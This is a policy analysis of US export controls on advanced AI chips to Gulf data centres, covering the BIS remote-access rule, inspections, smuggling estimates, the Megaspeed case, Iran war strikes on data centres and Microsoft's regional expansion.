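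The terms for licensed chip exports to China are a better guide to the conditions that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) might attach to a Gulf licence. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires checks to prevent unauthorised remote access, and a list of remote users. Baker McKenzie adds that if a cloud provider is involved, the applicant must confirm that nobody will pass model weights trained on the chips to an undisclosed end user without BIS's permission. Prohibited users must also have no remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. These terms do not bind Microsoft's sites in the UAE today, but Microsoft would be sensible to expect similar ones if it applied to serve a large Chinese customer there.

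### Arguments over scope, cost and authorship

BIS defends the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls". Exporters already needed a licence to ship a chip to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, so it made little sense to let the subsidiary rent thousands of the same chips nearby. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, called the rule "an important step" against loopholes that China had used for years.

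The consistency argument is strong, though the threshold weakens it. If access to these chips is dangerous, it is odd to require a licence when a Chinese subsidiary buys one B200 but not when it rents 333. The best defence of the threshold is that without it, a provider would have to investigate every small customer, most of whom could do little harm with a few chips.

Industry objects more to the details than to the aim. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as the main points for companies to raise with BIS, and both affect cost. A provider that must keep Chinese customers on separate machines loses some of the efficiency of a shared cloud, where one customer's idle chips can serve another. Microsoft can absorb the cost, and it already knows who its largest customers are. A new Gulf operator faces a heavier burden because it must build a compliance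 department before it has much revenue, especially if it was counting on Chinese customers to fill its first building.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, rather than the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Before the rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the Commerce Department was completing it and that it could help answer the department's critics.

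BIS did not explain the arrangement. The arrangement has little effect on the rule's legal force, since BIS issued the rule as an amendment to its own regulations, but it could make the unclear parts harder to settle. The rule lists BIS officials as contacts for questions, and BIS has published answers to frequently asked questions. A company that asks how to count a shared pool of chips will therefore get its answer from an agency that did not write the text and may have to consult the Treasury or the White House first.

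## Judging whether the safeguards work

Customer checks and site security are useful only if somebody notices when a company fails to carry them out. The US government needs to know whether a chip in the Gulf is still where it should be and who is using it. An inspector can confirm a chip's location by reading its serial number. Identifying its users is harder, because they may be thousands of kilometres away and only the operator's records connect them to the chip.

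### Inspections by BIS

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) posts special agents, called export control officers, to American embassies and consulates. They visit foreign companies to check whether goods arrived and how the companies use them. One works in Dubai. The bureau's undated *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* lists the Dubai office as the contact for Israel and Malta too, and lists no post in Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Kuwait. This work is demanding in Dubai because many traders there import goods and send them on to other countries. The International Trade Administration's *United Arab Emirates Country Commercial Guide* warns American exporters to confirm where their goods will end up.

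Officers can inspect goods that arrived without a licence, so BIS can still ask to visit Microsoft's sites in the UAE, but it may know less about what should be there. A licence gives the quantity and the recipient. For exempt shipments, BIS has the declarations that companies file when goods leave the United States, but these do not cover servers that go straight from a factory in Taiwan to Dubai. BIS would have to ask Nvidia or Microsoft about those.

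BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, and its officers abroad carried out about 88% of them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's annual report. There were 12 such officers in June 2025, as reported in Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Each would therefore have done about

1,840 × 0.88 ÷ 12 ≈ 135 checks a year,

or two to three a week. The total covers all the goods that BIS controls, and BIS does not say how many of the checks were at AI data centres.

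| BIS enforcement | Earlier figure | July 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff or funded positions | 247 | 299 | 669 |
| Officials abroad | 12 | 25 | 65 |
| Annual budget | | $122 million | $301 million |

The figure of 247 comes from the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* and counts staff. The later figures, from Kessler's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), count positions, some of which may be empty. Kessler told Congress that BIS's enforcement resources were "spread too thin". He was asking for money at the time, but the workload of two or three checks a week per officer supports his claim.

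### Reports, audits and location checks

| Method | What it can confirm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Visit by US officials | The chips are on the site that day | Remote users, and anything that happens after the visit |
| Company report | What the company knows about its chips and customers | False reports, and customers who deceived the company |
| Outside audit | Staff follow the agreed security procedures | Anything outside the agreed scope |
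| Chip that reports its location | A working, connected chip is within a certain distance | Who is using it, and why another chip has stopped responding |

Of these methods, only company reports regularly cover customers. Humain has to report to BIS under its authorisation for 35,000 chips, but BIS has published no similar requirement for Microsoft in the UAE.

An audit's value depends on the standard the auditor applies, and outsiders do not know that standard for most Gulf sites. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, has urged BIS to clarify what it requires of Saudi and Emirati companies. GAO, the audit office of Congress, has recommended that BIS consult the other departments that review licences before it changes or removes a condition. Without that consultation, BIS could drop a condition that the Defense Department had insisted on.

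A trusted server can also help to verify a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Shenzhen is about 5,900 kilometres from Dubai, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 59 milliseconds to reach a server in Dubai. The test can therefore rule out China quite easily, but it can't reliably distinguish Dubai from southern Iran, a couple of hundred kilometres away.

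In December 2025 Nvidia said it was developing optional software that could check a chip's location, and Congress is considering bills that would require such checks. A customer in Shenzhen could still remotely use a chip that passed the check.

### Are server racks easy to count?

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, argued in 2025 that fears of smuggling from large Gulf data centres were exaggerated. The racks are taller than a person and weigh more than a tonne, so an inspector could simply visit and count them.

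He is right about racks that a company has already installed. Microsoft's GB300 licences of September 2025 covered perhaps 70 to 105 racks, which one person could count in a morning. Even the planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would be manageable. At the 3.1 kilowatts per GPU in Humain's plan, it would hold about 1.6 million GPUs in 22,000 racks. Suppose 1% of the racks, containing about 16,000 GPUs, had disappeared. An inspector who checked 300 racks at random would have a

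1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

chance of finding at least one missing. The inspector would need a reliable list of what should be there, which is easier to get for licensed chips than for exempt ones.

Counting chips helps much less when they disappear before they reach a data centre. Many AI servers are also far smaller than a GB300 rack, with eight GPUs in a box that a few people can lift.

### How many chips reach China illegally

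Nobody knows precisely how many AI chips are smuggled into China. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because they relied largely on press reports and other public evidence, and had to make assumptions about how much smuggling nobody had noticed.

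The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips reached China in three months of 2025. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that is about 20,000 chips, or 80,000 a year if the rate continued. The annual figure is consistent with the think tank's range, though the newspaper counted only sales it could find.

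BIS has also approved large exports to China. Chip companies applied to send more than 3.4 million chips to Chinese companies over six months from December 2025, and BIS approved 879,868, according to Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026). The Pentagon believed some of the buyers had links to the Chinese army. The approved total is more than six times the median estimate of chips smuggled in 2024, though some approved chips may not have been delivered.

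These approvals weaken the case for treating every old A100 in Doha as a grave danger. They matter less for the newest chips, because BIS's case-by-case policy for China covers chips only up to a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000, and a GB300 has a TPP of 60,000. A Chinese developer that can buy H200s legally still has a strong reason to seek GB300s abroad, and the Gulf may soon have hundreds of thousands of them.

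### Prosecutions, and the lack of a Gulf case

The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department said in a joint statement that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. At $50,000 per chip, those servers could hold around 50,000 chips. The case became public in March 2026, and the charges are still allegations.

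The other cases are smaller. The Department of Justice's *US authorities shut down major China linked AI tech smuggling network* describes one defendant who was awaiting sentence and two others who faced charges. The department's *US citizens and Chinese nationals arrested exporting artificial intelligence technology* describes charges against four people over alleged exports between September 2023 and November 2025.

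Fines are a poor guide to how much chip smuggling BIS catches. Total penalties for export violations rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties came from one case against Cadence over chip design software.

Prosecutors do not appear to have publicly accused any Gulf data centre of sending advanced AI chips to China. The nearest thing to evidence is a January 2025 Reuters report, in which an unnamed source said that organised smuggling networks had operated from the UAE, Malaysia and Singapore. UAE trading companies have also featured for years in American cases about other goods bound for Iran and Russia.

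The clean record of Gulf data centres is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about what will happen with hundreds of thousands of chips that arrive without licences. Until recently the data centres had only a few thousand of the best chips, which were closely watched and came with licence conditions. Just Security reported that only a "first batch" of G42's authorised chips had arrived before July 2026.

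### Megaspeed and the Nvidia affair

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that began as a spin-off of a Chinese gaming business, is the best-known test of how BIS responds to suspected diversion. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed that month and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.

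The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The Commerce Department paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request (EconoTimes, *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request*, 2026).

The case became a political scandal in November 2026 because of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive. He resigned after admitting to extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspected of spying for China, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). She had left Megaspeed in August 2025, the company said.

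Huang was gone for less than two weeks. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, days after its chair had said the board did not intend to (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). President Trump had publicly asked for his return. Trump cited the attorney general's assurance that officials had nothing to show Huang had broken the law (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

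Hours later, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. BIS did not say that any chips had been diverted, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out.

| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
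|---|---|
| BIS investigated Megaspeed and inspected it in June 2025 | Confirmed by the US government |
| Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025 | Confirmed by the US government |
| Megaspeed sent Nvidia chips to China | Alleged; Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no charges had been reported by 11 November |
| Alice Huang spied for China | A suspicion that the press attributes to US officials |
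| Jensen Huang broke the law | No evidence, according to President Trump |

On 4 December Nvidia disclosed "material weaknesses" in its internal financial controls, which it linked partly to personal relationships that senior managers had not reported, according to Arab News' *Nvidia admits control failures as Trump defends Huang* (2026). The disclosure does not establish that Nvidia broke export rules, and the company is still investigating its compliance. But it is awkward for BIS, which relies on Nvidia to scrutinise its customers.

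BIS took 17 months from the inspection to the blacklisting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, while Trump said Lutnick had been careful not to upset China. The criminal investigation may also have made BIS cautious. But BIS acted within two weeks of Huang's resignation, while a senator was proposing a law to force a decision. Public pressure probably explains the timing better than new evidence does.

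Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether BIS had worded the listing broadly enough to block chips made abroad. BIS rejected this and seems to have the better argument, because its rules already cover 3A090 chips made anywhere in the world.

For the Gulf, the case suggests that a supplier can react much faster than the government. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed about a month after investigators asked for its records. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to pay more attention to end-use checks in the region, though he said this before Huang's return. Extra checks would mostly affect local operators, since Microsoft is a much less likely front for a Chinese buyer.

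### Ties with China

Critics of hosting the best chips in the Gulf worry most about China. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* calls the Gulf states' ties to the United States ambivalent. G42 used Huawei equipment before its deal with Microsoft, and the Emirati telecoms company e& still works with Huawei. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that the UAE's help in the Iran war does not prove that it can "keep a data center secure", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*.

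Just Security argued in August 2026 that the UAE exemption had removed the limits on remote use by Chinese companies, because those limits were in licences that no longer applied. The remote access rule closed much of this serious gap in November, although a Chinese company can still rent up to 333 B200s without triggering the rule.

Supporters reply that American companies will run most of the sites. Reuters' sources said in 2025 that US companies would get four fifths of the UAE's chips. To use chips in a data centre that Microsoft runs, a Chinese company would have to deceive Microsoft or one of its resellers, and American courts could punish Microsoft for ignoring the deception. That argument doesn't apply to chips that G42 or Humain owns. For those chips, the US government has to trust a state-linked company to refuse customers that the company's own government may want to please.

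### American leverage

A Just Security article argues that control over computing power is one of the most valuable assets the United States has, and that the administration gave it away for very little. Critics found no new security commitments by the UAE. *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, May 2025) proposed judging the deals by whether Trump used American leverage to reduce the risks. The July exemption does poorly on that test, since BIS published no security terms for the sites.

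The United States can quickly revise the UAE's status, as Squire Patton Boggs notes, and G42 has to satisfy BIS again by April 2027, so "gave away" is too strong. The United States mainly loses influence over chips that have already arrived, which will keep working for years after a dispute.

The US government has more power over a Microsoft data centre, because it can give orders to Microsoft. But Microsoft has planned to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE alone, and a sudden ban on chip shipments would hurt the company and its customers as well as the Emirati government. A threat to cut off shipments therefore becomes less believable as American companies build more in the Gulf.

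### Use by authoritarian governments

The American organisation Freedom House rated all four countries "Not Free" in 2025. Their governments could use AI to search through intercepted messages or identify critics from video. Much of this would need far fewer chips than training a leading model.

Microsoft's contract reportedly forbids G42 to use its services or AI chips for surveillance. A case outside the Gulf shows how such a ban can be enforced. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit in Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft could do this because it ran the machines. But it acted on a newspaper's investigation, and does not normally read what its customers store.

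Microsoft would have no such switch for servers that a government owns. BIS has approved the UAE's ministries and armed forces to receive advanced chips without a licence, and a ministry that ran an openly available model on them would not need Microsoft. The objection is therefore much stronger for government-owned chips, but it still applies to Microsoft when a police force or intelligence agency is the customer.

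### Theft of models

Just Security warns that the US government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf, which could make it harder to protect model weights. The risk applies to both G42's and Microsoft's data halls, and may be greater in Microsoft's because the company runs some of the most valuable American models in the UAE.

No theft of model weights from a Gulf data centre has become public, but a careful thief would try to leave no trace. Keeping models in the United States would not remove the danger. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer in California with stealing AI secrets for the benefit of Chinese companies. Gulf data centres carry added risks from local contractors and from a host government that could demand entry. The simplest protection for models that their owners consider especially dangerous is to keep them out of those data centres. Customers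 in Dubai could still use them remotely, from servers in the United States.

### Business links with President Trump's family

Sheikh Tahnoon, the Emirati national security adviser who chairs G42, bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. Just Security notes that the purchase came before the Commerce Department authorised G42's chips in November 2025.

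The Abu Dhabi investment company MGX also invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using the Trump-linked company's stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. The issuer of a stablecoin typically backs it with safe assets and keeps the interest. At 4%, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the tokens remained in use. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that BIS promised in July 2026 to look favourably on chip licences involving MGX.

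Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democratic member of Congress, said this could be "an illegal pay-to-play scheme". The White House denies any conflict of interest. The order of events fits the accusation, but it also fits the official explanation, since the UAE fought alongside the United States and promised large investments. No public evidence shows that the payments bought the chips. The promise to MGX is the hardest part to attribute to the war, because BIS made it to one named investment company that it had not approved for the list.

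Microsoft was not a party to either cryptocurrency deal, though it partners with MGX in a separate AI infrastructure fund. The approval Microsoft received is easy to justify without those deals, because BIS gave seven other American companies the same terms.

### Would Chinese suppliers take over?

Supporters also argue that if the United States refuses to sell chips to the Gulf, the Gulf will buy them from Huawei. The Middle East Institute calls the sales to G42 and Humain part of "Compute Diplomacy", the use of chips to build alliances. Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, argued at a Carnegie Endowment event that Gulf states can offer the AI industry capital and energy (Bhakta, 2026).

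The evidence for a Chinese takeover was weak in 2025. Kessler told Congress in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all would stay in China. A month later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered Gulf buyers only a few thousand of its older chips. Huawei's output has probably grown since then, so the argument may become stronger.

The argument that buyers refused American chips will turn to Huawei is more convincing for G42 and Humain, which choose their own hardware, than for Microsoft, which would not install Huawei chips if BIS refused a licence. Microsoft would serve its Gulf customers from another country or leave them to a rival. The argument also does not show that BIS must drop its conditions, because G42 scrapped its Huawei equipment to win Microsoft's investment and American chips while it still needed a licence for every shipment.

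## Judging what could delay the buildout before 2030

Before July 2026, licences tightly limited Microsoft's AI capacity in the UAE. The 200 megawatts that Microsoft announced with G42 could power about 64,500 GPUs at 3.1 kilowatts each, the figure in Humain's plan, but Microsoft's September 2025 licences covered perhaps 5,000 to 7,500 GB300s. Microsoft can now ship the rest without a licence, so its pace depends on having a safe building, electricity, chips and customers. In Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, it needs a licence too.

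### What the war has done to data centres and cables

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. Within days, drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and several in Bahrain, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, reported structural damage, power loss and, in some buildings, water damage from firefighting. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

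When AWS gave an update on 15 September, its Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in several availability zones, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). In the UAE, AWS could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of its three zones. Most customers had restarted in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. AWS was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no reopening date, and promised another update "in the coming months".

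A direct hit on a data centre can cause a longer delay than a licence application. AWS had been trying to recover from one for more than six months, while exporters selling mainly outside China waited a median of 135 days for a licence.

As of September, the UAE had been largely spared attacks since May, while several other Gulf states still faced threats, Geo News reported. The UAE's reprieve may not last, since the Revolutionary Guards have named OpenAI's Abu Dhabi campus as a potential target, according to *Microsoft adds $2B to its Gulf spending through 2030* (Constantin, 2026).

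The strikes also exposed a weakness in how cloud companies protect data. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* emphasises that a region's availability zones are usually close enough together for one wave of drones to reach several. Keeping a copy in another region is safer. Microsoft has two regions in the UAE, but according to آيفينيكس, its new Saudi region has no paired region, the partner site to which Azure can copy data. A Saudi bank that must keep its data in the kingdom would have no second Microsoft region to use. Oracle already has two Saudi regions, in Jeddah and Riyadh, and markets them for recovery within the country.

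The evidence that the war has damaged subsea cables is much weaker. The Red Sea cuts that slowed Microsoft's cloud happened in September 2025, before the war. Gulf cables are still vulnerable, because many of those serving Kuwait, Qatar and eastern Saudi Arabia pass through the Strait of Hormuz, where repair ships can't easily work during fighting.

### What Microsoft has changed in response

Microsoft's most concrete response is the $400 million for cables. Constantin quotes Smith as writing that a variety of routes "allows traffic to be rerouted around disruptions". Overland cables would help most if they let traffic avoid Hormuz. They would keep a Kuwaiti ministry connected to a backup in Europe, but they would not protect servers from drone strikes.

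The company also assessed its local partners' digital resilience, starting in the first week of the war. It has since promised Gulf governments stronger commitments on data protection and continuity of service, and earlier in 2026 it said it was developing a new approach to the physical security of data centres, according to ServerNews. It has not said what that involves. Tom's Hardware reported in *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* that the UAE is considering underground data centres. Burying the servers would protect them from most drones, but generators, power lines and much of the cooling equipment would probably stay above ground.

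Microsoft has not announced any cut to its Gulf plans, but a cut in one country would be hard to detect because the company refuses to break down its spending by country. It could move money from Kuwait to the UAE without changing the total.

### Budget, power and construction

Microsoft's budget may limit its building in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait before licensing does. The plan adds roughly $2.1 billion to the earlier UAE promise. Constantin counts the $400 million for cables as part of the new money, which would leave $1.7 billion, while ServerNews treats the cables as extra. At the $45 billion a gigawatt that G42's chief executive has estimated, which is high enough to include the chips, Microsoft could build

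$1.7 billion ÷ $45 billion ≈ 0.038 gigawatts, or 38 megawatts,

across the three countries, or 47 megawatts if the cables are extra. Humain's October expansion alone is up to 84 megawatts. The estimate is rough because $10 billion is a minimum, some of the money will pay running costs, and Microsoft has already paid for its Saudi buildings. Still, it suggests a plan for ordinary cloud services with some AI chips, rather than for training large models in Kuwait.

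Microsoft's UAE budget looks large enough for the announced capacity. At about $50,000 per GPU, 64,500 GPUs would cost $3.2 billion. The company has budgeted $5.5 billion for capital spending there from 2026 to 2029, and G42's subsidiary Khazna is supplying the building.

Electricity should not stop a 200-megawatt project in the UAE, where the Barakah nuclear plant alone can generate 28 times as much, or 5.6 gigawatts. But the planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would need almost as much power as the whole plant produces. Kuwait has the least reliable power supply of the four. It imposed planned power cuts in 2024 and 2025 because it could not meet demand, so a new data centre there may need its own generation or a guaranteed supply.

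Microsoft has published aims for its Gulf energy use but no supply contracts. ServerNews reports that the company wants to buy more carbon-free electricity and prefers cooling systems that consume no water. Such systems usually need more electricity than ones that evaporate water, and this extra demand is significant in a Gulf summer.

Construction delays are harder to judge. ServerNews has also reported that the war worsened shortages of building materials and data centre components. The first part of the 200 megawatts is due by the end of 2026, but Microsoft gave no update on it in September, Constantin notes. This is weak evidence of a delay, since the deadline was still three months away and Microsoft had just cited security as a reason for withholding details.

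### Chips, memory and insurance

In late 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the company had a greater shortage of powered buildings than of chips, and had chips in storage that it couldn't plug in. A finished data hall in the Gulf was therefore valuable to Microsoft, provided the company could legally install chips there.

Memory has since become a more serious constraint. AI chips need a fast type called high-bandwidth memory, and three companies make nearly all of it. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that, according to the market researcher IDC, supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of all available memory capacity. Justin Copie, who runs an AWS partner company and has an interest in selling computing capacity, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce it is.

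These shortages affect Microsoft everywhere, so they do not by themselves explain why a Gulf site would fall behind one in Texas. But they make licensing delays more costly. When GPUs are scarce, Microsoft has little reason to hold a batch for Riyadh while it waits for a BIS licence, because it could install the same GPUs in Dubai and earn from them immediately.

There is little public evidence on insurance. Ordinary commercial property policies usually exclude war damage, so an owner needs special cover or must bear the risk itself. A hall with 100 GB300 racks holds 7,200 GPUs, worth about $360 million at $50,000 each. Microsoft could survive that loss, but a local developer that borrowed to build the hall might not, and its lenders could insist on cover before releasing any money. According to Constantin, the attacks on Amazon's sites paused investment decisions across the region, which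 may reflect such worries.

### Local demand

Microsoft's own figures suggest strong demand in the UAE. It estimated that 70.1% of the population used AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 17.8% worldwide, as reported in Channel Post MEA's *UAE Tops Global AI Adoption Index for the Third Consecutive Year*. However, these figures cover how many people use AI, not how much computing they need or where the servers must be, and people in the UAE can use chatbots hosted abroad.

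Competition may matter more in Saudi Arabia. Google opened a cloud region in Dammam in November 2023, and AWS said in August that its Saudi region was on track for December 2026, آيفينيكس reports. Microsoft is entering a market where banks and ministries already have local suppliers. Many of them use Microsoft's office software, which should help it win business. But to win the most demanding customers, it may have to offer powerful AI chips locally. Microsoft could lose some of those sales because of licensing, even if the region opens on time.

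The war could raise or lower demand. Some of Amazon's former customers in Bahrain may want a new provider in the Gulf, and others may have decided to keep their data in Europe.

### Three bills and the annual defence bill

Congress passes a defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, almost every year. Members attach other measures to it because it is so likely to become law. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version for fiscal 2027 (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators from the two chambers then have to agree on one text, usually in December.

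Supporters want that text to include three bills on chips.

| Bill | Main requirement | Effect on Microsoft in the Gulf | Place in the defence bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | The government must notify Congress before it lets powerful chips go to China and a few other adversaries, and Congress could block the export | Could remove some licence requirements | Senate version, since July 2026 |
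| Chip Security Act | Controlled chips must be able to verify their location before export | Would cover new chips for all four countries | Supporters were still pressing for it in November |
| MATCH Act | The government must press allies to match US limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China | No direct effect | Supporters were still pressing for it in November |

The AI Overwatch Act matters most to Microsoft, although it is mainly meant to control exports to China. The House version, introduced in December 2025, would also let trusted American companies that met security standards send chips without a licence to their own data centres in most other countries. If the final law kept that exemption and applied it to D:4 countries, Microsoft could supply Riyadh and Doha almost as easily as Dubai.

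Senator Jim Banks got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), but that does not make it likely to survive the negotiations. In 2025 the Senate's version included another chip measure from Banks, the GAIN AI Act, and negotiators left it out of the final law.

The Chip Security Act would apply more widely but probably delay Microsoft less. As introduced in 2025, it gave companies 180 days to add location checks using methods that already worked, and required them to report suspected diversion. Nvidia was already developing software for the location checks. A delay would be more likely if Congress required features built into the hardware.

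The scandal over Nvidia's chief executive gave supporters of the bills new arguments. Hancock reports that in mid-November Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer urged Congress to pass them, and John Moolenaar called for chip controls in the defence bill.

### What the new Congress could do

Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Any of the three bills that has not become law by then expires, and its supporters must introduce it again. The new majorities could attach chip rules to the next defence bill, including security standards for UAE sites that receive chips without licences. They could also fund more BIS inspectors and licensing officers, which might shorten the wait for a Saudi licence.

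Congressional committees can act without the president's agreement. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees BIS, is well placed to lead it and has already challenged the agency over slow licensing. Hearings and subpoenas could reveal the unpublished terms for G42 and Humain, and could make officials more cautious about signing new licences for the Gulf.

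The new majorities in Congress could embarrass the administration over the UAE exemption much more easily than they could reverse it by law. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can cancel a recent agency rule by a simple majority in each house, but President Trump could veto the resolution. Overriding the veto would take two thirds of each house, including many Republicans. The July 2026 rule may also be too old for this procedure, depending on how many days Congress sat before the end of the year.

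### How quickly the administration could end the UAE exemption

The administration can reverse the exemption quickly and by itself. BIS could remove Microsoft from Supplement No. 8, or move the UAE from Country Group A:5 back to D:4, with a final rule that takes effect on publication. It could act even faster by writing directly to a supplier, as it did in April 2025 when it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China.

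Microsoft would have little chance of stopping this in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions under the Act from the usual court review of agency action, so Microsoft could mainly bring constitutional claims or argue that BIS exceeded its legal powers.

Chips already running in Abu Dhabi would keep working, though BIS could restrict replacement parts and later transfers. The chips would lose value as newer ones appeared, so an operator that could not replace them would fall behind within a few years.

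Trump has little reason to end an exemption that he granted to a wartime ally and eight American companies. The bigger risk comes on 20 January 2029, when the next president takes office with almost a year of Microsoft's UAE spending plan still to run. Microsoft could reduce this risk by shipping chips early, but only as fast as data halls are finished, and it would have fewer of the newest chips when the plan ends.

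### Decisions to watch

| Date | Decision or event | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar and Kuwait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Congress normally settles the defence bill | Possible location checks on new chips | Possible location checks; perhaps no licence for Microsoft's own sites | Same as Saudi Arabia |
| 31 December 2026 | First part of the 200 megawatts is due | Space for more chips | No change | No change |
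| 19 January 2027 | Comments close on the remote access rule | BIS could change how Microsoft counts shared chips | Same as UAE | Same as UAE |
| 17 February 2027 | Operators need licences for large existing Chinese customers | Matters only if Microsoft has one there | Same as UAE | Same as UAE |
| 6 April 2027 | G42's approval ends unless BIS extends it | New G42 chips need licences; Microsoft's do not | No change | No change |
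| Mid-2027 | Humain plans to begin large-scale installation | No change | A new US approval for Humain would be a good sign for Microsoft | No change |
| December 2027 | Likely date of the next defence bill | Congress could set security terms | Congress could ease or tighten licensing | Same as Saudi Arabia |
| 20 January 2029 | A new US president takes office | Could end the exemption | Could change licence policy | Same as Saudi Arabia |
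| No date | BIS could exempt another Gulf state | No change | Microsoft might no longer need licences | Same as Saudi Arabia |
| No date | Microsoft chooses a site in Kuwait | No change | No change | Lets it apply for a Kuwaiti licence |

### A test for a stalled site

A missing export licence blocks the most powerful chips but seldom holds up construction, electrical work or ordinary servers. The clearest sign of one is a finished, powered data centre that offers storage and databases but no access to advanced AI chips, while the same company is installing those chips in a country where it needs no licence.

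| Likely cause | Signs that point to it | Signs against it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing licence | Ordinary services run, but the best chips are absent; the company has them in Dubai | The whole site is closed |
| Lack of power | The substation is late; nearby factories or data centres are waiting too | Other tenants in the building are running at full load |
| War risk | Work stopped after an attack; several companies paused together; lenders withdrew | Rivals are opening similar sites nearby |
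| Weak demand | The company has a licence but has not used all of it; it cuts prices or sublets space | Customers are on a waiting list |
| Chip shortage | The same model is late in every country | The company is sending that model to newer sites elsewhere |

Company statements are less useful than these signs. A developer that has run out of money may blame Washington, and a company with a pending licence application may say nothing. A delay can also have more than one cause. For example, a war can raise the cost of borrowing, which delays a substation, and the company may then wait to apply for a licence until it knows when the power will arrive.

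Microsoft's Saudi Arabia East region is a useful case because its construction finished long before its planned opening. In December 2024, a Microsoft employee told Rahman (2024) in *Azure hosting available in Saudi Arabia?* that all three zones were built and that Microsoft expected to open them in 2026. The power and cooling equipment was in place, but Microsoft had yet to install the computing hardware, according to Channel Post MEA's *Microsoft to be Ready with New Data Center in Saudi Arabia*. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) narrowed the opening to the fourth quarter, and in August it chose November.

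آيفينيكس cautions that the region's "coming soon" label on 28 November does not prove a delay, because such lists often change on opening day. A moderator on Microsoft's forum had also called the fourth quarter a target rather than a confirmed date.

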